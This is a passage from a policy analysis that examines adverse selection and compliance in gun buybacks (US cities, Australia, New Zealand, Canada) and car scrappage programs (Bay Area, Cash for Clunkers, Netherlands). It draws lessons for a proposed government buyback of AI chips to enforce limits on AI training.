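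Adverse selection would explain the lack of an effect, since gun crime stays the same if owners hand in guns that nobody would have used in a crime. Ferrazares and colleagues offer this as one explanation and say they would expect such selection when cities pay well below market value and don't vary the price with quality. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *Gun buybacks are popular but are they effective* (2022), Anderson blames "the voluntary nature of these things".

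However, the programs were so small that the study would have found the same result even if the guns collected had been a random sample. The median buyback collected 157 guns, or four for every 10,000 people in the county. Americans own about 1.2 guns each, so that is about 0.03% of the 12,000 guns that 10,000 people would own on average. The mean was 14 guns per 10,000 people, or 0.12%. If gun crime fell in proportion to the number of guns, it would have fallen by no more than a tenth of the 1.2% that the study could rule out.

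Wheeler (2022), a former criminology professor, reaches a similar conclusion in a different way in *Gun buy back programs probably dont work*. The United States has at least 300 million guns and about 500,000 gun crimes a year, so removing 600 guns at random might prevent one crime a year. At that rate, the median buyback would prevent about a quarter of a crime. Wheeler estimates that city programs would have to be about 20 times larger to produce a noticeable fall in gun crime.

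The study does rule out very favorable selection. If 7% of a month's gun crimes is at most two, a typical city in the sample had no more than about 340 a year, and 1.2% of that is at most about four. The study would therefore have detected an average reduction of a dozen crimes in the first year after a buyback. So either the buybacks did not collect large numbers of guns that were about to be used in crimes, or the sellers quickly replaced them. But the crime figures can't be used to determine whether the guns were a random sample or were less likely than a random sample to be used in crimes. The inventories from Milwaukee and Boston are better evidence on that question.

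Seattle's program may have collected one of the larger shares of a city's guns. Callahan and colleagues say that its roughly 1,700 handguns were less than 1% of those in the city's homes, but this doesn't fit their own survey. They may have divided by all 236,702 households instead of the 14% that had handguns, or about 33,000. If each of those homes had one handgun, the program collected about 5% of the total, and if each had two, it collected 2.6%. They still found no significant change in gun crimes, injuries or deaths, though they acknowledged that their study couldn't have detected a small one.

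### Other aims

Many organizers and supporters would say that buybacks shouldn't be judged by whether crime falls. A Sacramento police officer told Childress (2022) that he hoped to prevent thefts and accidental shootings by letting people dispose of unwanted guns safely. Sacramento's incoming sheriff said in the same article that the guns turned in were not the ones used in crimes. Both can be right, because an old revolver in a bedside drawer may never be used in a crime but could still kill a child who finds it.

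Selection may even help if the aim is safety at home. In Seattle, 21% of participants were afraid that someone in their home might get hurt, and two young women handed in guns that family members had used to kill themselves. Dru Stevenson, in a reply to Wheeler, argues that ten of 200 old guns might otherwise have been used in suicides, and that police gain goodwill and useful information. Wheeler answers that supporters should have evidence for these benefits, because the money could go to other local programs. A research review covered by the Journalist's Resource found a possible small reduction in suicides among older white men, but no effect on homicides.

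Collecting an old gun from a worried grandparent is a success by this standard, but it does little to disarm criminals. A chip program could also have secondary aims, such as recycling electronic waste, but they would not help enforce a limit on AI training.

### What carries over to chips

The Boston result is probably the most applicable to chips. A city that pays only for handguns gets more handguns, so a government that pays only for H100s would presumably get more H100s. But many of those could be faulty, much as many of Boston's handguns were cheap .22s. The Long Beach tiers suggest that paying more for the best items may achieve little if the payment is still below what their owners could get elsewhere.

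Adverse selection could be stronger among chip owners, because they are mostly businesses and can resell their chips. Many gun owners wanted to get rid of a gun they disliked or feared, whatever it was worth. At the 2026 Long Beach event, some people handed in guns for nothing after the gift cards ran out. A company would be unlikely to give up a working H100 for nothing when it could sell it.

The danger of a gun depends mainly on who has it, so researchers have to guess from a surrendered gun's type and owner whether collecting it did any good. A chip's contribution to a training run depends largely on its performance and on how many other chips it is linked to. Officials who test a surrendered chip can therefore directly estimate the capability removed, without waiting for a change in something like the crime rate.

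Handing in part of a collection also reduces the danger less with guns than with chips. Half of America's civilian guns belong to about 3% of its adults, who own 17 each on average. A collector's seventeenth gun adds little to the danger, and an owner who hands in half of a collection can still commit a murder with the rest. Each additional H100, however, increases how much its owner can train. By the MIRI draft's arithmetic, someone with 32 H100s could reach the draft's training ceiling in about a year, but would need about two years after handing in half of them.

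## Car scrappage programs

A car scrappage program pays owners to give up old cars, which a dismantler then destroys. Governments have used these programs to reduce air pollution and, in recessions, to help carmakers sell new cars. They offer better evidence on adverse selection than gun buybacks do, because researchers can use odometer readings to estimate how much driving a program prevented.

Vrijburg and Dimitropoulos (2025), in *Money for nothing?*, write the environmental benefit of scrapping a car as

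*b* = *km* × *r*

where *km* is the distance that people would still have driven the car and *r* is the pollution it emits per kilometer. This leaves out the pollution from whatever replaces it. Officials can guess *r* from the model and age, but the owner knows much more about *km*. At a flat price, the owner of a worn-out car gains the most by selling, so the program tends to attract cars with few kilometers left.

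### Tracing cars in the San Francisco Bay Area

In 1990 the oil company Unocal offered Los Angeles residents $700 for any car built before 1971, according to Access Magazine's *Scrapping Old Cars*. Unocal then counted the pollution this had supposedly prevented toward the emission limits on its refineries. If nobody would have driven the cars anyway, the program increased pollution, because scrapping them prevented no emissions but allowed the refineries to emit more. Public agencies soon set up their own programs, and the Bay Area's became the largest publicly funded one.

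Sandler (2012), in *Clunkers or Junkers?*, estimated how much pollution the Bay Area program prevented, using California's Smog Check records from 1998 to 2010. The state requires this emissions test for most cars about every two years. Testers also record the odometer reading, so two tests of the same car show how far people drove it in between. The records cover both the cars that owners kept and the ones they sold to the program.

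From these records he built a history of use for each retired car and for similar cars whose owners did not retire them early. The later driving of the similar cars is an estimate of how much the retired cars would have been driven.

Suppose a retired car has ten close matches. Four of their owners scrap them almost at once, and the other six drive 10,000 miles each over the next two years. The average is 6,000 miles, so scrapping the retired car prevented 6,000 miles of driving. An agency that assumed the car would have stayed on the road and covered 10,000 miles would have overstated the benefit by two-thirds.

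Vrijburg and Dimitropoulos report Sandler's estimate that the program took cars off the road about 3.8 years early. But people would have driven them relatively little in that time, so the program prevented much less pollution than its planners had expected. The state's rules assumed that a retired car had three years left, which is less than Sandler's estimate, so the shortfall seems to have come mainly from how little people used the cars.

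Sandler also found that the program became steadily less cost-effective, which he attributes to the depreciation of the vehicle fleet. As the old cars wore out, each had less driving left, so the same money prevented less pollution. This decline would have happened even if owners had offered a random sample of their cars. Adverse selection was a separate problem that lasted throughout the period he studied.

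Matching can only control for what the records contain. An owner may know that the gearbox is about to fail, but a Smog Check doesn't test the gearbox. If owners of such cars were more likely to sell them to the program, the matched cars would have been in better condition than the retired ones, and even Sandler's low estimate of the driving prevented would be too high.

### Why owners sold

Access Magazine also reports a survey of over 1,200 people who sold cars to the Bay Area program, along with nearly 7,500 forms that sellers filled out between 1996 and 2000. Sellers thought their cars would have lasted about three more years, which is close to Sandler's figure. Without the program, a quarter said they would have junked the car or donated it to charity, a little over a quarter would have kept it, and about 40% would have tried to sell it.

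Roughly three-quarters of the cars might have stayed on the road without the program, though some sellers would not have found a buyer. But participants drove their cars less than the California average, and almost half switched to another car they already owned, so many of the cars the program bought were spares. The program appealed more to people with household incomes of $30,000 or less than to richer people, but it mostly missed poorer people who drove an old car every day, because they would have needed another car and $500 was unlikely to buy a reliable one.

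Over half of the sellers thought they could have gotten more than the program's $500 through a newspaper advertisement, and the median estimate was $600. One seller said his wife didn't like strangers coming to the house to look at the car. These owners' reservation values were below the market price because selling privately takes time and trouble. A university lab with a few old accelerators might also accept less to avoid that trouble, but a cloud company that sells thousands of boards at a time probably wouldn't.

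Officials can predict an owner's reservation value, the lowest payment the owner would accept, fairly well if they collect the right information. *Fleet Turnover and Old Car Scrap Policies* (Alberini, Harrington and McConnell, 1998) followed owners of old cars over time and found that a car's mileage and condition were good predictors of this value, which also fell systematically with the car's age. A program that pays the same amount for every old car doesn't use this information.

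### Cash for Clunkers

The best-known scrappage program is the Car Allowance Rebate System, or "Cash for Clunkers", which the US government ran in the summer of 2009. Buyers received $3,500 to $4,500 toward a new, fuel-efficient car for scrapping an old one that used a lot of fuel. The program spent about $3 billion. *Cash for Clunkers*, by ACEEE, a research group that promotes energy efficiency, reports nearly 677,000 participants and an average payment of $4,200.

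In *Evaluating "Cash-for-Clunkers"*, Li, Linn and Spiller (2011) estimated how many of these people would have bought a car anyway by comparing the change in American car sales with the change in Canada over the same period. Ferrazares and colleagues used the same method, difference-in-differences, for gun buybacks, but compared cities instead of countries. Li and colleagues found that the program caused about 360,000 extra sales and that about 45% of the spending went to people who would have bought a new car anyway.

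The Brookings Institution, a think tank, attributed about 380,000 sales to the program and thought 320,000 participants would have bought in the same period without it, according to Streetsblog's *Brookings Cash for Clunkers Wasn't Worth It* (2013). *Accelerator or Brake?* (Green, Melzer and colleagues, 2016) compared owners of eligible cars with owners of similar cars that just missed the criteria, and put the number of sales due to the program at roughly 500,000. With ACEEE's count of participants, that implies only about 26% would have bought anyway.

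The length of the period counted affects the estimate even more than the choice of comparison group. Vrijburg and Dimitropoulos cite three studies in which a fall in sales over the following months completely offset the increase. About half of the sales were additional if we count only the summer, but the share may be close to zero over a year or so.

These figures describe purchases of new cars, so the 45% is not the share of old cars that owners would have scrapped anyway. Suppose someone had already decided to replace a truck that August. Without the program, a dealer would have taken it in part exchange and resold it, and the next owner might have driven it for years. The program didn't cause the purchase, but it did destroy a truck that somebody would have used. The same could happen with chips whose owner would have upgraded anyway.

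The climate benefit was still small for the money, at $91 to $301 per ton of carbon dioxide according to Streetsblog. Linn (2020), in *How Targeted Vehicle Scrappage Subsidies Can Reduce Pollution Effectively*, thinks many of the scrapped cars had only a few years left, and notes that people tend to drive a car relatively little in its last years.

### Rules about which cars qualify

Scrappage programs try to limit adverse selection by refusing some cars. Since July 2025, the Bay Area Air District has offered $2,000 for cars from model year 2000 or older. Its eligibility rules also cover whether the car runs, where its owner registered it and whether it can pass an inspection.

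The Bay Area Air District's *Vehicle Status and Requirements* requires that the car be driven to the dismantler under its own power. This excludes wrecks in back yards, which owners would otherwise offer first. However, a car that can manage only that one trip still qualifies, and so does a reliable spare that nobody drives.

The car must have been registered in the Bay Area as an operable vehicle for 24 months. Without this rule, dealers could buy cheap old cars elsewhere and bring them in for the payment. The rule also makes it harder to revive an abandoned car for the money. The agency does allow a lapse in registration of up to 181 days if the owner pays the overdue fees and registers the car for at least 90 days before the sale. A local owner who was about to scrap a properly registered car can still take part.

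The 24-month period ends on the date of sale, so a dealer could register cars and wait until they qualified. The Dutch government closed this loophole in its 2009 program by requiring participants to have owned their cars since before March 2008, over a year before it announced the payments. It also excluded old cars in dealers' stocks.

**The car must pass inspection.** A Bay Area car within 60 days of a required Smog Check must pass it to qualify. Access Magazine explains that the owner of a car that fails could presumably repair it, and any reduction in pollution would then be due to the inspection law. The rule therefore targets additionality by excluding cars that the law might have forced off the road. The agency also rejects cars with tampered emission controls and cars that are on the road only because of a waiver for repair costs. But a car whose next test is more than 60 days away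 needs no new test, and a passing result doesn't show how much the owner drives.

The inspection rule also excludes some of the dirtiest cars. A separate California program, under section 44062.3 of the Health and Safety Code, pays low-income owners $1,500 and other owners $1,000 for cars that failed their latest Smog Check. These cars have a high *r* but possibly a low *km*, since their owners might have had to stop driving them anyway.

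The state has had trouble deciding how much proof to require. Another of its programs accepts only cars with "sufficient remaining life". Under an earlier text of section 44125 of the California Health and Safety Code, owners could show this by passing a recent Smog Check. A later text, published by the legal website Counsel Stack, refers only to "completing" one, and a car can complete a check without passing it. Under either text, proof of current registration may be enough.

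These rules do little to reduce selection among owners. At the time of Access Magazine's survey, the Bay Area program already required cars to run, be registered locally and have a valid smog certificate, yet the people who relied most on old cars still kept them.

### What the Dutch rules achieved

The Dutch program is useful because Vrijburg and Dimitropoulos could measure scrapping directly from a national register of all cars. It ran from May 2009 to April 2010 and paid between €750 and €1,750. Gasoline cars had to date from before 1996 and diesel cars from before 2000. Besides meeting the ownership rule, participants needed a roadworthiness approval valid for at least three more months, and they had to buy a newer or cleaner replacement.

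To estimate the effect, Vrijburg and Dimitropoulos compared cars that met both the age and ownership rules with cars that failed one or both, before, during and after the program. In a narrower test, they compared people who had owned an old car for slightly more than the required 15 months with those who had owned one for slightly less. Nobody could have known the cutoff in advance, so the two groups should have been alike.

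In the broader comparison, the program roughly doubled the scrapping of eligible gasoline cars, adding 8.3 percentage points to a normal rate of 8.4% a year, or about 69,000 extra cars. About 72,000 of the 832,000 eligible gasoline cars took part (8.6%), so few of the participating cars would have been scrapped that year without the program. Allowing for statistical error in the number of extra cars, the share that owners would have scrapped anyway could be as high as 15%, still lower than the quarter of Bay Area participants who would have junked or donated theirs.

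About 60% of the extra scrapping came from people who would otherwise have sold their car to somebody else that year. The rest came from people who gave up their car earlier than planned. The narrower test suggests that most of the effect lasted. Among 14- and 15-year-old gasoline cars, only about 15% of the extra scrapping would otherwise have happened by May 2013, though this estimate is less precise.

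The roadworthiness and ownership rules probably helped, but it is unclear how much, because the Dutch government never ran the program without them. The requirement to buy a replacement may also have put off people who just wanted to get rid of a wreck. That requirement was much stricter for diesel cars, where the replacement had to be almost new, and owners turned in only 2.7% of eligible diesel cars. Diesel cars were also generally worth more, so the payment was less tempting.

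High additionality did not make the program good value. Vrijburg and Dimitropoulos estimate that the cut in exhaust emissions was worth about 30% of the average subsidy for a gasoline car, although they warn that the figure depends heavily on their assumptions. So a program can pay more than the public gains from removing the items, even if owners were about to scrap almost none of them.

### Paying according to remaining use

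A government could pay more for cars that would otherwise pollute more over their remaining lives, instead of refusing cars. Linn, an economist at the research organization Resources for the Future, simulated this for the American car fleet. He first modeled a flat payment of $500, offered in 2020, for scrapping any vehicle more than ten years old. He used historical data on how scrapping responds to a car's value to estimate how many extra cars owners would scrap, then simulated the fleet to 2050. The flat payment cost the government $610 for each ton of carbon dioxide it prevented.

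He then kept total spending the same but made the payment proportional to a vehicle's estimated future emissions, based on its age and whether it was a car or a light truck. The cost per ton fell by about 25%, to roughly $460. The formula paid less for older cars because, although they pollute more per mile, their remaining mileage falls faster with age than their pollution rate rises.

Age and vehicle class account for only about half of the variation in odometer readings, so two cars of the same model and year can differ greatly in how much more they will be driven. In a simpler model based on survey data, Linn found that using the odometer cut the cost by another 32% compared with using age, class and emissions rate. He estimates that the best-targeted payment costs about $300 a ton, half as much as the flat payment.

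These are rough estimates from a simulation. Linn assumes that all cars of the same model and year last for the same number of miles, so a car that has been driven 100,000 miles has 50,000 more miles left than one that has been driven 150,000. A car with low mileage and a failing engine would get a high payment under this formula. Linn says that targeting reduces adverse selection but doesn't eliminate it.

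### Testing chips and checking their logs

The nearest equivalent of driving a car to the dismantler is running a benchmark, a standard computing task with a known result, when the owner delivers a chip. In the fictional fleet of 1,000 boards, the owner handed in 100 failed H100s along with its V100s and A100s at a flat $5,000 each. If the program required a successful benchmark run, it would refuse the failed boards and save $500,000, lowering the cost per H100-equivalent from $24,600 to about $20,500. It would still remove the same 122 H100-equivalents of capability. To remove more capability, the program would need a different payment, such as one based on chip performance.

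Refusing failed boards also leaves them with their owners, who might repair some, so the MIRI draft suggests buying broken chips at a reduced price. California's separate payment for cars that fail a Smog Check is a precedent for treating working and failed boards differently. A government could make the full payment only for boards that pass a benchmark and offer a small amount for those that fail.

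To catch intermittent faults like the ones on Delta, the program would need to test each board for several days and check the operator's logs. That would cost more than a short benchmark, since each board needs a server, power and cooling throughout the test.

Requiring proof of recent use would serve some of the same purpose as the registration rule for cars. Data centers often keep job logs, which show what ran on each chip and when, and they may also have power records. A program could require a year of these records for each serial number. Dealers then couldn't buy old V100s and surrender them the next week.

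If the year of logged use could fall after the program's announcement, owners would have a reason to keep chips busy with pointless work. A V100 drawing 300 watts all year uses about 2,600 kilowatt-hours, which costs $260 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour and is small beside a $5,000 payment. The program should follow the Dutch example and ask for logs from before the announcement. An owner could still forge those, so officials would want to check them against purchase records and electricity bills.

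However, a rule about recent use suits cars better than chips. A car that nobody drives doesn't pollute, so there is little point in buying it, but someone could still use an idle H100 in a prohibited training run. Officials would do better to accept idle chips that work, and to use the logs and purchase records to establish how long the owner has had them.

Even a chip that passes a long benchmark and has a full set of logs may have been due for disposal. The V100s that the owner in the example planned to shred this year could pass both checks, because they work and the owner has been using them. To estimate how many surrendered chips would have stayed in service, a government would need a comparison like Sandler's, using usage records for similar chips whose owners did not take part. California had comparable records for cars because it inspected them across the whole state, including cars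 outside the program.

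## Firearm buybacks with price lists: Australia, New Zealand and Canada

Australia, New Zealand and Canada have all run national gun buybacks. Unlike the American city programs, these paid more for better guns and were accompanied by new laws that made it a crime to keep a covered gun once an amnesty ended.

A ban changes what an owner will accept. Someone with a rifle worth $2,000 would normally refuse $500 for it. After a ban they can't legally sell it or shoot with it, so if they intend to obey the law, they will accept almost any payment. An owner who is willing to hide the rifle compares the payment with what a secret rifle is worth to them, less the risk of a fine or prison. The price probably matters most to owners in between, who dislike the law or doubt that anyone will enforce it.

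### Australia in 1996 and 1997

In April 1996 a gunman with a semiautomatic rifle killed 35 people at Port Arthur, Tasmania. Within two weeks the federal and state governments agreed to ban semiautomatic rifles and shotguns, as well as pump-action shotguns. The federal government paid for a buyback, which the states ran. From October 1997, anyone who kept a banned gun risked a heavy fine or imprisonment, according to Medical Xpress.

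A committee of experts drew up a single price list at market value for all the states, so that owners couldn't shop around for the best offer. Reuter and Mouzos report that owners handed in 643,726 banned guns for about A$320 million, or roughly A$500 each. Those guns made up about a fifth of all the guns in the country, banned or not.

However, a weapon's market value is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The Northern Territory paid A$440,000 for 22 Second World War aircraft cannons, nearly 9% of its total compensation, though critics doubted that the cannons were a danger to anyone.

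Only Victoria published a breakdown by type. Nearly half of the guns it collected were low-powered rimfire rifles, and almost all the rest were shotguns. Importers had brought about 51,000 military-style guns into Australia between 1988 and 1997. If a quarter of those had gone to Victoria, which has a quarter of the population, and owners had surrendered them all, they would have made up about 6% of the guns collected there. The breakdown suggests that Victoria collected fewer than that. Owners may have kept them, but much of Australia already restricted such guns before 1996, so Victoria may have had few of them.

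South Australia's theft records suggest that the powerful guns left people's homes. Thefts of guns in the most restricted category fell from 280 in 1996–97 to fewer than ten a year by 1998–99. But as Reuter and Mouzos point out, owners who had illegally kept such guns were unlikely to report them stolen.

The payments allow another rough check. All the states used the same price list, so a state where owners held back their better guns should have paid less per gun.

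| State | Guns collected | Average payment | Estimated share of banned guns handed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasmania | 34,584 | A$568 | 90% |
| Victoria | 207,409 | A$491 | about 70% (registered guns only) |
| New South Wales | 155,774 | A$536 | perhaps 50% |
| Queensland | 130,893 | A$517 | perhaps 50% |

New South Wales and Queensland collected the smallest estimated shares but paid more per gun than Victoria. This suggests that owners there did not keep mainly their best guns, but the evidence is weak because the shares come from the police and a campaign group, and because owners in different states may have had different guns to begin with.

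### Low-risk guns

Reuter and Mouzos call the Australian program a massive buyback of low-risk guns, because criminals had seldom used the banned types. They attribute 16% of homicides between mid-1992 and mid-1999 to these guns, or 10% without the 35 deaths at Port Arthur. Excluding those deaths could lower the share that much only if the percentages refer to gun homicides, which were less than a quarter of all homicides. The banned guns therefore accounted for perhaps 2% or 3% of Australian homicides outside Port Arthur.

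Australia's buyback had a different problem from adverse selection, because the government, rather than the owners, chose low-risk types of gun for surrender. It left out handguns, which Australia already regulated tightly, and their share of gun homicides rose from less than a sixth in 1992–93 to half in 2000–01.

Two economists replied in comments published with the chapter. Anne Morrison Piehl agreed that a buyback will generally attract the least risky guns in any pool, but argued that a government can narrow the pool, for example by refusing to pay for old or broken guns. Jim Leitzel compared the program with Britain's 1997 handgun ban. Handguns were used in most British gun crime that didn't involve air guns, and police thought nearly all licensed owners had complied with the ban. But by 2001 gun crime was close to its record level again.

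The British case suggests that targeting a high-risk type of gun isn't enough if the dangerous owners have no license and ignore the offer. Australian figures fit this, since licensed owners using registered guns committed only 11 of 117 gun homicides in the two years after the buyback.

Another objection is that the government wanted to prevent massacres, and for that purpose the banned guns were not low-risk. Four of the six years before the year of the Port Arthur massacre had at least one mass murder with a gun, and none of the following five did. Piehl calculated a 13.5% chance of five such years if nothing had changed, but the correct figure is about 0.4% (0.33⁵). She used 0.67⁵, which is the probability of a gun massacre in all five years. The change is therefore harder to attribute to chance than she thought. Scoop's *Decline in Gun Deaths Doubled Since Australia Destroyed 700,000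 Firearms*, a press release about a study led by Simon Chapman, extends the period without mass shootings to ten years.

A chip program would make the equivalent mistake if it published a careful price list for chips that nobody would use in a prohibited training run.

### New Zealand's condition grades

In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. New Zealand's parliament banned most semiautomatic guns the next month, and the police ran a buyback from June to December.

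The Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* (2020) describes how the police set the payments. The consultants KPMG estimated a base price for each make and model from market values just before the attacks. An assessor then inspected each gun and gave it one of three grades.

| Condition | Share of base price | Payment if the base price is NZ$2,000 |
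|---|---|---|
| New or near-new | 95% | NZ$1,900 |
| Used, but working as well as a new gun | 70% | NZ$1,400 |
| Poor: broken, unsafe or uncomfortable to use | 25% | NZ$500 |

The assessors graded 58% of the guns as new or near-new and 2% as poor. In Sacramento's buyback, nearly a quarter of the guns did not work. New Zealand also collected more powerful types of gun than Victoria had. About 63% were centerfire semiautomatics, which generally fire more powerful ammunition than rimfires, and another 22% were rifles that could fire at least 11 rounds from one magazine.

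The program didn't collect mostly junk, even though it paid for broken guns. That doesn't prove that owners gave up their best guns, because nobody knows what share of the banned guns in private hands were near-new. If that share was 80%, owners kept a disproportionate number of the near-new ones. Some assessors may also have graded generously to avoid arguments.

The grades saved money. If guns in each grade had the same average base price and the remaining 40% were in the middle grade, the police paid about 84% of the base price on average. Paying 95% for every gun would have cost about 14% more. By comparison, the tiers in Long Beach reduced the total by less than 3%.

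A detailed list takes work to maintain. The first version covered 314 guns and the last 454, because the police hadn't known what people owned. Owners who thought their gun was worth at least 30% more than the listed price could pay NZ$138 for a panel to value it. KPMG also had to allow for owners taking a gun apart and claiming for the pieces, which could be worth more than the whole gun.

Dealers were supposed to receive only the wholesale cost of their stock, while private owners received closer to the retail price, so dealers had a reason to present stock as a personal collection. The police tried to stop dealers from using the public collection events, but about 20% of dealers handed in personal items there before the block worked. The Office of the Auditor-General doesn't say how many of those items were really stock. A chip program that paid cloud companies and small labs at different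 rates would face the same problem.

### What share of the banned guns came in

By February 2020, New Zealanders had handed in 61,332 banned guns or had gunsmiths modify them to comply with the law. To calculate the compliance rate, the police needed to know how many banned guns there had been. They had no general register, so they started with an estimate of about 1.2 million guns in total and guessed what share the law had banned.

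| Assumed number of banned guns | Basis of the estimate | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 54,910 | recorded military-style guns, plus 5% of rifles and 1% of shotguns | 112% |
| 60,000 | 5% of all guns | 102% |
| 172,525 | recorded military-style guns, plus 20% of rifles and 2% of shotguns | 36% |
| 240,000 | 20% of all guns | 26% |

The two lowest totals must be wrong, since owners can't hand in more guns than they have. The other totals put the compliance rate anywhere from 26% to nearly 100%. Most of that range comes from the guess about rifles, because each percentage point added to it raises the total by about 7,600 guns. The Office of the Auditor-General concluded that it could not determine the level of compliance. In *$139m gun buyback a disaster from start to finish*, published by Scoop, David Seymour, leader of the opposition party ACT, compared the result only with the highest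 estimate.

The count of 61,332 slightly overstates how many guns left private hands. By late December 2019, it included at least 2,717 guns that owners kept after gunsmiths permanently modified them.

The police did have records of one group, the military-style semiautomatics that had already required special permission. Of 15,037 on record, owners had handed in 10,009 (67%) by February 2020. Another 4,211 were going through other official channels, such as applications to keep a gun for pest control, which brings the total to 95%. Police could telephone the owners, who knew they were on record. Owners of unrecorded guns could keep them with much less risk, so their compliance may have been lower, but this can't be checked without knowing how many such guns there were.

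A register helps only if it is accurate, and it can list too many guns or too few. In Victoria, owners handed in about 210,000 banned guns, but a fifth of these had never been on the register. The register listed 220,000 banned guns, so owners handed in 168,000 of those, or 76%, rather than the 95% that the raw totals suggest. This is slightly above the 70% that Reuter and Mouzos give. If many more unregistered guns were never handed in, the rate for all banned guns was lower still.

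In Britain, by contrast, official records overstated the number of legal handguns. Firearm certificates covered about 200,000 handguns, and owners handed in 162,353, or about 81% of that number. This percentage understates compliance because some certificate holders had never bought the gun they had permission to own, and others had already sold theirs abroad or had it destroyed.

### Canada's assault-style firearms program

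Since May 2020, Canada has banned about 2,500 makes and models of what its government calls assault-style firearms, including the AR-15. Owners could look up the compensation for their guns in an online portal. They could also have a gun permanently deactivated, export it or give it to the police without compensation.

Canada tested its program for individual owners over six weeks in autumn 2025. CityNews' *Ottawa says 25 banned guns were collected and destroyed* (2026) reports that the trial took place in Nova Scotia. The Government of Canada's *Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program Pilot* attributes some of the trial's difficulties to a short deadline, unclear instructions and a confusing website. Officials had also chosen a place with few license holders, so the trial is weak evidence of how owners would respond to the prices.

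Owners across Canada had from 19 January to 31 March 2026 to declare their guns. In total, 37,869 owners declared over 67,000 guns (Government of Canada, *Declaration period for the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program closing*, 2026). The government had budgeted for 136,000 (Taylor, *67,000 firearms declared under Liberals' 'buy back' program*, 2026).

The declared total reached 68,793 guns by June, after officials finished processing late cases. The government estimates that individuals held 166,555 banned guns, according to Juno News' *Liberal gun 'buyback' hits roadblock*, which cites a reply to a member of parliament. On that estimate, owners declared 41% of them. An earlier government estimate of 125,000 to 175,000 would put the rate between 39% and 55%.

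There is good reason to distrust these totals. The same reply gave a combined figure of about 180,000 for individuals and businesses, which leaves only about 13,400 for businesses. But businesses had claimed compensation for 74,073 by June, more than five times as many. If officials were that wrong about businesses, which keep sales and stock records, their figure for individuals could be far off too. Combining the two groups would give about 143,000 out of 180,000, or 79%, which could make the program look successful.

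Businesses had less reason than individuals to keep their guns. An individual might keep a rifle out of attachment, or in the hope that the law would change. The ban left shops with stock they could no longer sell to ordinary customers, so they would accept a low price for it. Rebel News' *ATIP* reports that 187 businesses supplied 12,143 guns in the first phase.

Owners may also declare a gun and never hand it in. Rebel News, which opposes the program, reports that owners later withdrew thousands of declarations, and that the government had not published a final count of the guns it collected from individuals. The Canadian Coalition for Firearm Rights, a gun owners' group, had called on them to withdraw (Wilson, 2026, *WITHDRAW from the ASFCP*). Rebel News' *Public Safety Canada lists $58.4 million in buyback payouts to gun owners* gives the amount paid to individuals, but converting that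 amount into a number of guns requires knowing which models they were.

### Separating the price from the ban

All three countries combined the payments with a ban, so their results don't show what either would have achieved alone. Australia collected about 340 guns for every 10,000 people, compared with four in the median American buyback, a voluntary city program. But Australia also paid far more per gun and ran its program for about a year, so the ban can't account for the whole difference.

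Some owners gave up guns without payment. In New South Wales, they handed in 37,000 unregistered guns of legal types for nothing, alongside 155,000 banned guns for which they were paid. In New Zealand, 8.7% of the guns came in under the amnesty, which offered protection from prosecution but no payment. The Sydney Morning Herald's *Australia Reloads as Gun Amnesties Fail to Cut Arms* (2013) reports that Australia has destroyed more than a million guns since 1988 and that owners received compensation for 728,667 of them. So the law can bring in guns without payment, but perhaps mostly guns their owners cared little about.

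The threat of punishment may have been weaker than the laws suggest. In New South Wales, possessing a banned gun carried up to 14 years in prison. But of 284 people convicted there of the lesser offense of having a gun without a license, only 11 went to prison. Most received fines, which averaged A$439.

New Zealand's payments and amnesty ended on the same day, so its timing doesn't help separate the two effects. In Canada, owners had to declare their guns by the end of March 2026 to be paid, but they could legally keep them until at least October. Anyone who expected to give up a gun eventually had good reason to declare it and be paid. Those who didn't declare were presumably planning to keep their guns, betting that the ban would be overturned, or unaware of the offer. A higher price might have persuaded some of them to declare.

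It was reasonable for owners to hope the courts would overturn the 2020 ban. Canada's Supreme Court agreed in March to hear a challenge to it, and according to the Government of Canada's *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes* (2026), the amnesty will last until 90 days after the ruling, which the government expects in 2027. If the ban survives, the number of guns that owners then surrender will better indicate what the law can do without payment.

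Attitudes differed even under the same prices and law. Owners in British Columbia declared 15,600 guns and those in Alberta 7,334, according to the Government of Canada's *Number of assault-style firearms declared by province and territory*, though Alberta's population is only slightly smaller.

The same difficulty applies to the quality of the guns. Paying in proportion to value removes the incentive to hand in the worst guns first, but so does banning particular types, because a law-abiding owner then has to give up near-new rifles as well as worn ones. New Zealand might have collected much the same guns at a flat price, though owners of expensive guns would have resented it and more of them might have refused.

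Leitzel argued that compensation can be worthwhile even if it brings in no extra guns, because it builds support for the ban. Piehl suggested that a ban might not be feasible without compensation. If so, the question of how many guns the ban and the compensation would each collect alone may have no practical answer.

### The buyback Australia announced in 2025

In December 2025, two gunmen used legally owned guns to kill 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney. The federal government announced a new national buyback, but the plan stalled over who would pay for it and how to run it, according to The Straits Times' *Australia’s New South Wales to start gun buyback spurred by Bondi attack* (2026). Only New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory have joined.

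The New South Wales program opened on 2 November 2026 and will run for a year. UA.News' *Gun buyback begins in New South Wales* lists payments of A$450 to A$1,000, depending on the type of gun. A second phase in 2027 will pay up to A$10,000 for more valuable guns. In the first month, owners handed in 1,949 guns and applied to hand in another 8,946, according to Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026). Together, these make up 4% of the 274,000 guns that the state says could be handed in.

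This buyback doesn't test prices without a ban, because existing owners know that an obligation is coming, even though they don't yet have to surrender anything. Crosby (2026), in *Gun buyback starts before rules are set*, reports that the state hadn't settled who could keep extra guns. Only six police stations accepted guns in November, and owners had already booked every available appointment, so the first month's total mostly reflects how many guns the police could process.

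Unlike the 1996 ban, the new law mainly limits how many guns a person may own, which brings adverse selection back. Recreational hunters may own up to four guns, and farmers and sport shooters may own up to ten. The law also moves some types, such as straight-pull rifles, into a more restricted category.

Suppose a hunter has six guns worth A$200, A$300, A$600, A$1,500, A$2,500 and A$4,000, all of types that remain legal. The hunter must give up two to comply, and will choose the two cheapest. Even at the minimum payment of A$450 per gun, the state would pay A$900 for guns worth A$500, and the hunter would keep 95% of the collection's value. The higher payments in 2027 might persuade some hunters to give up a better gun instead, but only if the state offers more than the gun is worth to them.

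## Quotas counted in items: the 1990 European arms treaty and Macedonia in 2001

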